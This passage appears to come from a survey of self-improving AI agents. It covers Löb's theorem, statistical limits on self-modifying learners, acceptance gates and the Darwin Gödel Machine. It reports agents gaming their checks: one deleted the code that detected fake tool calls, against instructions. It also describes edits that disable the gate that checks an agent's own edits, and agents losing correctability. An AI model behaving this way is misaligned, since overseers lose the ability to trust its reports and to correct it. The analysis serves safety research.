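5. That sentence is L, so T has proved L. It can therefore prove that it proves L, and by step 4 it proves A.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then "if T proves A, then A" means that T is consistent. So a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

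### Why an agent can't approve a successor that reasons as it does

In a 2013 paper on tiling agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents that act on proofs. Suppose M₁ takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve a goal G. It wants to build a faster agent, M₂, that follows the same rule with the same system T. For example, M₂ might design bridges, and G might be that no bridge ever falls down. M₁ reasons about each design b that M₂ could build:

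1. If M₂ builds b, then T proves "if M₂ builds b, then G", because M₂ acts only on such proofs.
2. M₁ wants to conclude that if M₂ builds b, then G.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, M₁ needs T to prove: Prov(M₂ builds b → G) → (M₂ builds b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves "if M₂ builds b, then G".

M₁ can therefore approve M₂ only if, for every design, T already proves either that the design is safe or that M₂ won't build it. Knowing that M₂ requires proofs doesn't help. If M₁ had to check every design beforehand, it would have little reason to build M₂. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

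An engineer who trusts T can conclude that M₂'s bridges will stand. M₁ can't, even though it uses T for all its own decisions and has no evidence against T. M₁ would also have trouble trusting its future self, because that too is an agent that acts on proofs in T.

M₁ can't avoid the problem by predicting exactly what M₂ will do, because a successor is most useful when it can find answers that M₁ can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to approve a successor whose particular actions it can't foresee. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares used the term "Vingean reflection" for an agent's reasoning about successors smarter than itself.

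### Successors with less and less trust

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Given a system T₀, let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence A, the axiom that if T₀ proves A, then A is true. T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ includes the assumption that T₉₉ proves only truths. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈.

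The stock of 100 lasts 100 generations. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve another agent that uses T₀, so the chain stops. Starting with a million levels only delays this, and an agent that rewrites itself often could use them up quickly. Starting above all the finite levels doesn't help either, because the first successor would have to use some particular finite level, such as the millionth, and the countdown would begin there.

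This also fails to preserve a bias. Each agent trusts its own reasoning strictly less than its predecessor did, so the logic gets weaker with each successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways for an endless series of agents to approve one another without falling below a chosen level of strength. One, which they called parametric polymorphism, leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified. Every agent reasons about a level κ without assuming a value for it, so each can pass on the same form of reasoning instead of counting down from 100. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it depends on a number that no agent ever specifies. The mathematician Nik Weaver called both constructions clever and said they had a "nonstandard flavor", which he thought was probably unavoidable for the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed it.

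### Replacing truth with assertibility

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) first considers an easier problem, in which the second agent only proves theorems. Suppose a machine may launch a rocket once it has proved that the launch is safe. If an assistant that reasons in the same system reports that it has found a proof, the machine can't conclude from the report that the launch is safe. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct. If the proof is too long to write out, the machine can't check it.

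Weaver shows that it isn't enough for designers to tell the machine to launch if it proves that a proof of safety exists. The machine might prove "either the launch is safe, or T proves that it is safe", which ought to be just as good but is neither a proof of safety nor a proof that one exists. Or it might need to know that something holds for every number n. It may be able to prove that T proves each separate case without being able to prove the general statement.

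Weaver's solution adds a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but no general rule lets it infer A from the fact that A is assertible. The extended system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. The designers then add a rule that if a sentence permits an action, the assertibility of that sentence permits it too. In each rocket example, the machine can prove that "the launch is safe" is assertible, so it may launch.

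This gives up some ordinary logic. The machine can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or not, because sentences such as "this sentence is not assertible" would then lead it to affirm a contradiction. More importantly, the machine never proves in general that assertible sentences are true. Instead, its designers have built trust in assertible sentences into its rule for acting.

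Weaver proved that the trust is justified for arithmetic if the original axioms are true, because the machine will then never prove that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. He also showed that consistent axioms aren't enough. Adding the false statement that the usual axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent to those axioms produces a system that is still consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

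Weaver says the problem becomes much harder if the second agent may also act. One answer is to forbid the second agent from acting. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean keeping the code that decides when to act fixed and letting the machine rewrite only the code that searches for proofs. The machine can then make its search much faster, and a mistake in the search does no harm as long as the fixed code checks every proof. But the machine can never improve the fixed code or correct an error in it.

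Weaver's other answer does let successors act. The first agent must prove that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, meaning "it is assertible that it is assertible that … G", with κ₁ repetitions. The second needs κ₂ repetitions, the third κ₃, and each number is one greater than the next:

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

An agent that trusts its successor adds one repetition, and the difference between the two numbers allows for it. No list of ordinary whole numbers satisfies all these equations. If κ₁ were 5, κ₆ would be 0 and κ₇ would have to be −1. But any finite number of the equations can hold together if κ₁ is large enough. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, so adding them all creates no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

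All the agents reason in the same system, and the chain never has to end. But each agent proves only that the statement "my action will achieve G" is assertible to a degree nobody can write down. It does not prove the statement itself. Weaver also assumes without proof that his earlier results carry over to this larger system.

### Too much trust

A chain of agents that trust one another completely would have a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares discuss the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. It can press the button now or leave the job to its successor, and it prefers to wait if it can prove that the successor will make sure the job gets done. If every agent in an endless chain can prove this about the next one, they all wait and nobody ever presses the button.

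Each agent has then proved something false, so a system that permits this reasoning is unsound. A deadline removes the paradox, because the last agent before the deadline has no one to leave the job to. The example shows that some of the trust Löb's theorem rules out would be misplaced.

### Trust in probabilities

People usually give weight to what they will conclude later without demanding proof that their reasoning will be sound, because they expect to have thought more carefully by then. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar result for logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. The probabilities behave like market prices, and the defining condition is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

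Garrabrant and colleagues derived a form of self-trust from this condition. Suppose an inductor gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a particular distant digit of π is 7, because it hasn't had time to calculate the digit. Its current probability for the claim, conditional on later giving the claim a probability above 0.9, should be at least about 0.9. This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection principle, except that the later probability reflects more computation as well as new evidence. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust, because the inductor never has to be certain that its later beliefs are true.

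The theorem holds only in the limit. Over a sequence of questions, the inductor's errors shrink towards zero, but there is no useful bound on how long this takes, so the inductor could be badly wrong about itself on any particular day. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is also far too slow for practical use. Finally, the theorem gives a reason to trust the later results of an inductor that keeps running the same algorithm, but an agent would need a further argument to justify replacing its algorithm.

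### Giving up introspection

Löb's proof needs step 2, in which T proves that it proves L. Ahrenbach asks whether an agent could avoid the theorem by lacking this ability. In logics of knowledge and belief, the corresponding rule is positive introspection, which says that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it. Ahrenbach points out that several standard logics include or imply this rule, and that they become inconsistent if the agent can also form self-referential sentences. He proposes two "Löb-safe" logics without the rule. In one, an agent believes a claim only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows the claim.

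Removing positive introspection blocks Löb's proof, but a shorter argument still produces a contradiction in both logics. Consider the sentence "I don't know this sentence". In both logics, whatever an agent knows is true, so if the agent knew the sentence, the sentence would be true and the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know the sentence. That is what the sentence states, so the agent has now proved it. In both logics, an agent also knows whatever it can prove, so it does know the sentence. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this "knower paradox" in 1960. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow self-reference, so his logics of knowledge would need a further restriction.

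An agent that acts on proofs also can't simply give up introspection. If T contains ordinary arithmetic, it can describe and check its own proofs, so step 2 holds whether or not the designers want it to. Ahrenbach's logics also don't address the original question of whether one agent could approve another.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but nobody had used this to prove that an agent would preserve itself. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

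Their main example is a bet with a being that can predict the agent perfectly. The being tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse, since paying then only loses money. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so this agent would want to change itself into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no need to change.

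In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a single policy for every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, as long as its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and so is equally good. They don't find the theorem very satisfying. An agent that decides everything in one calculation doesn't have to trust any later reasoning, so the theorem doesn't address the Vingean principle.

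In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time while unsure what it will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance its other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red. It would do better by changing itself into an agent that chooses a whole policy at once.

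Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. This lets them prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent already considers its own decisions good. They also try narrower assumptions, such as limiting each self-modification to the agent's response to a single observation. Their results avoid Löb's theorem, but so far they have had to assume much of the trust they set out to explain.

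### Learners that don't act on proofs

An obvious objection is that practical learners don't decide what to do by proving theorems. A language model has no list of axioms, and engineers adopt a new version because it does well in tests. Fallenstein and Soares accepted that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They argued that the work was still worthwhile because proof was the best formal model then available of an agent reasoning about a smarter successor, and they hoped its lessons would apply to real agents.

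Part of the problem clearly carries over. Any agent that builds a successor to find answers it can't find itself has to judge the successor's reasoning without repeating it. People who rely on an AI system face the same problem, and Demski and colleagues suggest that their case may matter even more than an AI system's trust in its successors.

It is less clear that Löb's theorem limits such agents much, because it is about what a system can prove, and an engineer who relies on tests doesn't claim to have proved anything. The success-story algorithm changed its learner many thousands of times without running into the Löbian obstacle. But tests can miss failures in situations they don't cover, so a learner that relies on them avoids the obstacle but accepts the accumulating risk that proofs were supposed to remove.

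Designers could also keep the learner from changing the level at which it would have to trust itself. A commenter on Demski's *seeking collaborators* accepted that the Löbian obstacle matters for a system that improves itself to superintelligence, but preferred research that assumes some "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. What the algorithm learns could still become very powerful, and its properties might be easier to prove. This resembles Weaver's restriction on which code a machine may rewrite, and the convolutional network whose weights can change while its symmetry stays. The designers then have to get the fixed level right and keep a capable learner from changing it through a route they overlooked, such as persuading an engineer to edit the code.

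## A learner that enlarges its own set of hypotheses

A learner that approves its own changes by testing them needs the test results to predict performance on new data. These results become less reliable as the learner enlarges its hypothesis class, because a large enough class contains a predictor that fits any finite set of examples by luck. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) worked out how large the class can become before the learner loses its guarantee of learning from data. They corrected several claims from their first version, published in October 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*.

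### Polynomials that fit anything

Suppose each input is a number x, and the learner has to answer yes or no. It chooses a polynomial p(x) and answers yes wherever p(x) is above zero. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once. Such polynomials can give two inputs any combination of answers, but they can't answer yes, no, yes to three inputs in increasing order. The VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way, is therefore 2.

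A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times, so it can't give alternating answers to d + 2 inputs, which would need d + 1 crossings. But whatever values we choose for d + 1 inputs, some polynomial of degree at most d matches them, so the class can label those inputs in every way. Its VC dimension is therefore d + 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Properties of VC classes of sets* proves the upper limit more generally. If the predictors are weighted sums of a fixed list of functions, here the powers of x from 0 to d, the VC dimension can't exceed the length of the list.

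The dimension matters because it limits how misleading a predictor's results on a sample can be. Let a predictor's true error be the share of new cases it would get wrong. If a class has VC dimension K, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rates of all its predictors on n independent examples are within

c√((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

of their true errors, where c is a constant. With c set to one and δ to 5%, polynomials of degree up to 9 need about 5,200 examples to bring this margin down to 0.05. Polynomials of degree up to 99 need about 41,200.

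Learning theorists call a class of predictors learnable if, for any margin of error above zero and any level of confidence short of certainty, some number of examples is enough to find, with that confidence, a predictor within that margin of the best one in the class, whatever distribution the data come from. This is true exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

Suppose the learner now chooses d itself. Raising d never worsens the best fit to the training data, since the larger class still contains all the old polynomials. With 150 examples at different values of x, some polynomial of degree at most 149 fits perfectly, even if the labels are random. A learner that rewards itself for fit therefore has little reason to stop raising d before 149, and new examples give it a reason to go higher.

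In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent changes itself only after proving that the change immediately raises its utility, much as a Gödel machine requires a proof before rewriting itself. If utility depends on how well the agent fits its training data, all these proofs can be valid while its predictions on new data get worse.

### The reachable envelope

Wang and colleagues consider every class that the learner's own policy could lead it to. They combine the predictors from all these classes into one set, the reachable envelope:

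G = the union of all hypothesis classes the learner can reach

The envelope depends on which changes the learner would accept. A program might be able to construct polynomials of any degree, but if it never accepts one of degree above 19, its envelope has dimension 20.

According to Theorem 1, the learner can still learn from finite data, for every data distribution, if and only if the VC dimension of G is finite.

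If the dimension is a finite number K, the margin above applies to every predictor in the envelope at once. Training error is then a reliable guide to error on new examples, whichever class the learner ends up in. The number of examples it needs depends on K and on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the number of edits.

If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples m is enough. For any m, there are 2m inputs that the envelope's predictors can label in every possible way. Suppose a fair coin decides the right answer for each of these inputs, and every example is equally likely to be any of them. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the inputs and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of new cases wrong. Yet some predictor in the envelope gets them all right. The oatmeal example in the first section used the same kind of average.

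Learning is still possible when the dimension is infinite. A learner can search polynomials of every degree, with a suitable penalty on higher degrees, and come close to any polynomial rule once it has enough data. But the amount of data it needs depends on the rule, which the learner doesn't know, so nobody can guarantee in advance that a particular number of examples will be enough.

The 2025 version stated the condition as a limit on the dimension of each class separately, which isn't enough. Suppose every edit gives the learner a class with only one predictor, a table that labels a finite list of inputs positive and all others negative. One predictor can't give an input both labels, so each class has dimension 0. But the learner can always switch to the table that lists exactly the positive examples in its data. That table fits the data perfectly and labels every new input negative. Together,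 the tables can label any finite set of inputs in every possible way, so the envelope has infinite dimension.

The 2025 proofs avoided this by also assuming that a single family of limited capacity contained all the classes. The revised theorem applies the limit directly to the union. Engineers may have a formula that limits the capacity of each network they consider, such as one based on its number of parameters, but the formula has to limit the capacity of all the acceptable networks taken together.

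### The Two-Gate rule

To keep the envelope bounded, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance gate with two tests, which they call Two-Gate. The designers first fix an envelope of VC dimension at most K that contains the learner's starting class. They also set aside n validation examples, separate from the training data. The learner accepts an edit only if:

- every predictor in the new class belongs to the fixed envelope, and
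- the new predictor's error on the validation examples is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.

ε is the margin from the formula above, and τ is the smallest real improvement that the designers will accept. In the worst case, chance makes the old predictor look worse than it is by ε and the new one look better than it is by ε. Requiring a drop of 2ε + τ leaves a true improvement of at least τ even then.

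Suppose K is 20, there are 10,000 validation examples, δ is 5%, τ is 0.02 and c is one. Then

ε = √((20 + ln 20)/10,000) = 0.048

so an edit must cut the validation error by 2 × 0.048 + 0.02, or about 0.116.

The 5% risk covers the entire series of edits. With 95% probability, every predictor in the envelope, including those the learner hasn't reached yet, performs about as well on the validation set as it would on new data. The learner can therefore reuse the validation set without adding to the risk, provided nobody used that set to choose the envelope or the thresholds.

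The rule also limits how many edits the learner can accept. If its true error starts at 0.30 and can't fall below 0.10, and every accepted edit removes at least 0.02, it can accept at most ten. With one reused validation set, it can accept at most two, because the measured error starts no higher than 0.348, can't fall below 0.052, and must drop by at least 0.116 with each edit.

A gate this strict will reject many good edits. An edit that reduced the true error from 0.30 to 0.20 would usually fail, because the measured drop would be about 0.10, which is less than the gate requires. To accept drops of 0.04 with the same τ, the designers would need about 230,000 validation examples.

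The gate also doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best predictor it could have. In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues claimed that, with enough training data, the learner would end close to the best predictor in the whole envelope. In the revised version, they compare the learner only with the best predictor in its final class. A learner might stop at degree 3 because no available edit gives a large enough improvement, even though a polynomial of degree 15 would do much better.

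The 2025 version also includes an experiment in which learners raised the degree of a polynomial model one step at a time. They had 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, with labels flipped at a rate of 35%. One learner accepted every increase in capacity that didn't raise its training loss, and it ended with a test loss of 0.409. Another, which used the Two-Gate rule, accepted a few early edits, then stopped, and ended with a test loss of 0.350.

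The experiment only weakly supports the theory. With c set to one and a cap of 31, the gate would have required the error rate to fall by more than 1.5, which is impossible because an error rate can't exceed 1. The experiment instead set c to 0.10, which makes ε about 0.075. But if a predictor's true error is 0.35, its measured error on 60 examples will differ from it by more than ε about 22% of the time, so the promised 5% limit no longer holds. The highest degree tried was 30. If capacity was counted as the degree plus one, the cap excluded nothing, and only the validation test restricted what the learner could adopt.

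### Guarding the gate

The proof assumes that the gate stays in force, but neither test stops an edit from changing the gate. An edit that stays within the envelope, cuts the validation error by 0.12 and deletes the capacity test would pass both tests. The learner could then enlarge its hypothesis class without limit.

In the revised version, Wang and colleagues accept that their guarantee holds only if nothing can change the gate, or if every permitted change to it keeps the same envelope in force. But something has to check that a proposed new gate keeps the envelope in force, and the learner must not be able to weaken that check either. If a second gate did the checking, it would need a third to guard it, and so on. Like the Tortoise's list of premises, the series ends only with a rule that the learner follows without first having to approve it.

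A gate could apply the same requirement to its own replacements, but then it would have to determine which ones enforce the limit, and no program can do this correctly for every possible gate. It could instead accept only replacements of a simple form, such as a copy of itself with a lower cap. If it had to approve a successor whose reasoning it couldn't follow, it would face the problem of trust that Löb's theorem creates for agents that act on proofs.

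Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, suggest keeping the gate outside the part of the system the agent can edit. They mention runtime monitors the agent can't change, external approval, and hardware limits, and acknowledge that each has weaknesses.

### How far the theorem applies

The proofs assume that all the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. An agent that acts in the world affects what it sees next, and if it also selects its own data, it can make its scores meaningless. For instance, if it dropped the validation examples it gets wrong, its validation error would fall to zero while its true error stayed the same. Under the theorem's assumptions, a learner may collect more independent examples but may not choose them by their labels without a statistical correction.

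Wang and colleagues also analyse one kind of edit at a time, and limits set separately for each kind can fail when edits combine. With one input, raising a polynomial's degree from 1 to 5 increases the VC dimension from 2 to 6. Going from one input to five at degree 1 has the same effect. If the learner does both, the dimension is 252, because the polynomial can include products of different inputs. In the 2025 version, they call for one limit on the whole system, but leave open how to calculate a useful one for a system that can change its architecture and its tools together.

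For edits to the training procedure alone, the revised bound on the average gap between test and training error grows in proportion to Me^(βM)/m. Here M is the sum of all the step sizes, m is the number of training examples, and β limits how quickly the gradient can change. In the 2025 version, the bound grew only in proportion to M. With β = 1, increasing M from 2.5 to 5 multiplies the revised bound by about 24. The proof also excludes learners that adjust their step sizes in response to the training data, which a self-improving learner would probably do.

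A finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee learning if an edit reduces the learner's memory. Suppose the right answer is yes for whole numbers at or above some threshold and no for those below it. The class of all such rules has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn. But a learner whose memory has only N possible states can produce at most N different predictors, so it can't closely approximate every rule in the class.

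The guarantee must cover the worst possible distribution, and this assumption is the hardest to reconcile with current practice. For ReLU networks, the 2025 version suggests a capacity limit proportional to W log W, where W is the number of parameters. If the constants are one, the limit is about 20 billion for a network with a billion parameters, and reducing ε to 0.01 would take about 200 trillion validation examples. Networks of this size often predict well after far less data, because real data are not the worst case and training favours some solutions over others.

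Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized network may generalise well, but that an agent that expands itself hundreds of times accumulates risk that such biases can't offset. This could be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it. An infinite envelope rules out a guarantee that holds for all distributions, but it doesn't show that performance will decline on any particular one.

A possible compromise is to let the cap K grow with the number of training examples, m. If K = √m, the cap rises from 100 at 10,000 examples to 1,000 at a million, while √(K/m) falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. The learner can use richer hypotheses as its data accumulate. However, the envelope is unbounded over the learner's lifetime, so Wang and colleagues claim only a separate guarantee for each sample size.

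### Keeping the ability to learn but losing the bias

A learner can satisfy the theorem at every step and still lose the bias it started with. Suppose its designers believe that x and −x should get the same answer, so they start it with polynomials in even powers of x, up to x¹⁸. This class has ten coefficients and VC dimension 10. The learner then proposes switching to all polynomials of degree up to 9, which also has VC dimension 10. Both classes lie within the envelope of polynomials of degree up to 19. If the switch cuts the validation error enough, it passes the gate, and the learner loses the symmetry constraint with no change in capacity.

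The assumption that a good answer lies somewhere in the envelope does persist. It is also a bias, and it can be wrong. If the right answer changes 25 times along the line, no polynomial of degree 19 can reproduce it, however much data the learner gets. Under the theorem, the learner still succeeds if it comes close to the best predictor in its class.

Designers could use the same gate to protect the symmetry by choosing an envelope that contains only even polynomials. Every class that passed would then have the symmetry, just as a convolutional network keeps its built-in symmetry at every setting of its filters. More generally, the first test can protect any property that the designers can define exactly for a predictor and check for a whole class, but they have to specify the property because the VC dimension alone doesn't identify it.

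### Whether the learner stays correctable

Theorem 1 doesn't ensure that a learner can still learn from new evidence. If an agent reduced its hypothesis class to a single predictor, the class would have dimension 0, which satisfies any upper limit on capacity. The agent would output the best predictor in the class, since there would be only one, but no evidence could change its answers.

In *Agentic Safety*, Wang and colleagues therefore propose preserving a different property. They call an agent teachable if, after any permitted series of self-modifications, people can still change its beliefs and decisions by giving it new information, such as corrections, revised rules or new goals. The change must also generalise beyond the cases that people corrected.

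An agent could lose this ability without wanting to resist correction. It might simplify its representations until it had no way to describe deception or consent, and then treat each correction about them as an isolated exception. It might also reduce the weight its update rule gives to human feedback. If each edit cut that weight by 10%, about 12% of it would remain after twenty edits, although the agent could keep improving at its main task. Or its gate might start rejecting edits that would make the agent easier to correct.

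Too much capacity can also be a problem, because an agent might store 50 corrections as 50 special cases and behave as before in the 51st case. It would look obedient whenever someone repeated one of the original cases. Continuing to train an agent on feedback therefore doesn't show that it is teachable, because the training can run normally yet have little effect on its general behaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding a "learnability floor" to the gate, so that an edit must also leave the agent responsive enough to correction. An auditor could give a modified copy of the agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, including on related cases outside the set. A fixed threshold would catch the gradual loss in the example above, as long as nobody lowered it to match each new version. But an agent could pass this test and still become insensitive to other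 kinds of correction. Wang and colleagues also propose reserving some capacity for correction, such as a group of weights that ordinary training can't alter.

The argument is mostly conceptual, and its only experiment is small and uses a synthetic classification task. One learner stopped training when its step sizes added up to 2.40, while another continued to 5.76. Their accuracies were almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. Both then received the same corrective training. On held-out correction data, the first learner's accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points and the second's by 0.44. The reported spreads were 0.39 and 0.33 points, so the difference of 0.06 is weak evidence that longer training made correction harder. The learners differed only in how long they trained, and neither modified itself.

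## Language-model agents that edit their own code and prompts

The learners in the last section mostly changed the set of predictors they could choose from. A language-model agent can change far more of itself, because much of it is text. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a harness, which gives the model instructions, lets it use tools such as a file editor, and stores notes from earlier tasks. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, notes and code without changing the model's weights. Some agents also train the model on data they have generated.

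*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, defines self-improvement in terms of inductive bias. It distinguishes an agent's way of doing tasks, the bias that governs how it learns, and the procedure that revises that bias. In a coding agent, for example, an instruction to run tests before submitting a patch is part of its way of doing tasks, while a rule for choosing which corrected patches to train on is part of its bias. Under the survey's definition, a process is recursive self-improvement only if the agent also revises the procedure that changes such rules, and then uses the new procedure. Many self-editing agents do not meet this definition. In most experiments, the researchers keep the base model, the benchmark and the rule for selecting new versions fixed.

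### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with scores on coding tests. The system started with one simple agent, built around a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose weights never changed. The agent could run commands and edit files, including the files of its own program, so improving itself was a coding task. The researchers assumed that an agent with better coding scores would also be better at editing itself.

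Each round had five steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent read the logs of its own test attempts and proposed one new feature.
3. It wrote that feature into a copy of its code.
4. The new agent attempted 10 coding tasks, and more if it did well.
5. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

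After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a second benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The models are now well out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The useful edits were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, or having it make several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

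Luck can't explain the whole gain. If all 80 agents had a true success rate of 20%, the highest score among them on a 60-task test would average about 33%. The edits also helped with a different base model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

The archive is a much weaker acceptance gate than a proof. A new agent could join it with a lower score than its parent, and the best agent's lineage included two such drops. The researchers allowed this because a change that hurts at first can make a later improvement possible. When they kept only the latest working version, one bad edit made further progress harder. To join the archive, an agent only had to be able to run and edit code, so the gate would not have rejected an edit that made an agent less honest without affecting its coding.

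Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that leaves out safety could let misalignment grow over many versions. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits while the researchers monitored the changes. The agents also couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix a fault in the base model. When its input was very long, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program insert special markers into its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2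 points, one for avoiding such imitations and one for using real tools throughout.

One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, because it had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

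The researchers hid the checking function from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more common when they didn't. Hiding the function wasn't enough, because the check relied on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. The Two-Gate rule has the same gap. It assumes that no edit can weaken the gate, but here an edit defeated the gate without changing the gate's code. Protecting a gate therefore requires protecting everything that supplies its evidence.

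### Systems that followed

Later systems changed how the search works or how much of it the agent can edit. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and the slightly older Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

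An experiment with Hyperagents shows that an unwanted change can persist. Pu and colleagues report that Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno gave the system benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. In response, the part of the system that writes modifications added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. This is unsurprising if the instruction didn't affect scores on the clean tasks, because selection would not have favored versions without it.

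### Accepting edits at a stated error rate

A common acceptance rule keeps any edit that raises the score on a validation set. Scores are noisy, so many edits that pass are useless or harmful. Several researchers have proposed rules with a known error rate, but they define that rate differently.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the chance that a system ever accepts an edit that fails to improve its score. One of the paper's tests works like a series of bets. It starts with a balance of 1 and compares the old and new versions on fresh examples. The balance grows by half when only the new version gets an example right, halves when only the old version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, the expected balance never rises, so the chance that the balance ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. Accepting an edit only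 if the balance reaches 40, which ten wins without a loss would achieve, therefore keeps the error rate for that edit to at most 2.5%.

To limit the risk over an endless series of edits, Wu and colleagues reduce the permitted error rate each time. For a total risk of δ, one suitable rate for the k-th test is

α_k = δ/(k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first edit gets a rate of 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. The rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted edit improves the score and the score never falls.

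The drawback is that later edits need more evidence. Suppose an edit really improves the score by 5 percentage points, and the designers want a 90% chance of accepting it. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 9,500 examples are enough for the first edit and about 20,100 for the hundredth. A gate can also keep wrong acceptances below any limit by rejecting every edit, so Wu and colleagues stress that designers should measure missed improvements too. But a gate that relied only on a brief screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful edit in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each.

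*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a more permissive standard. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted edits that lower the true score by at least a chosen tolerance, ε. TRUST can become less strict as it accepts more edits, because one mistake is then a smaller share of the total. A language model also advises on which candidates should get an easier test, before the gate receives any of their results.

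Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on question answering and programming with two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. On average, 45.59% of the edits that the simple gate accepted were worse than the version they replaced, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The average largest drop from an earlier peak also shrank, from about 5 percentage points to 0.05. TRUST ended with higher scores than the stricter statistical gates.

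Because TRUST compares each candidate only with the version before it, the tolerance allows the gradual drift described in the first section. With ε = 0.01, fifty edits that each lower the score by 0.009 would lower it by 0.45 in total, yet none would count as an error. Wu and colleagues mention that researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this decline "bio-creep".

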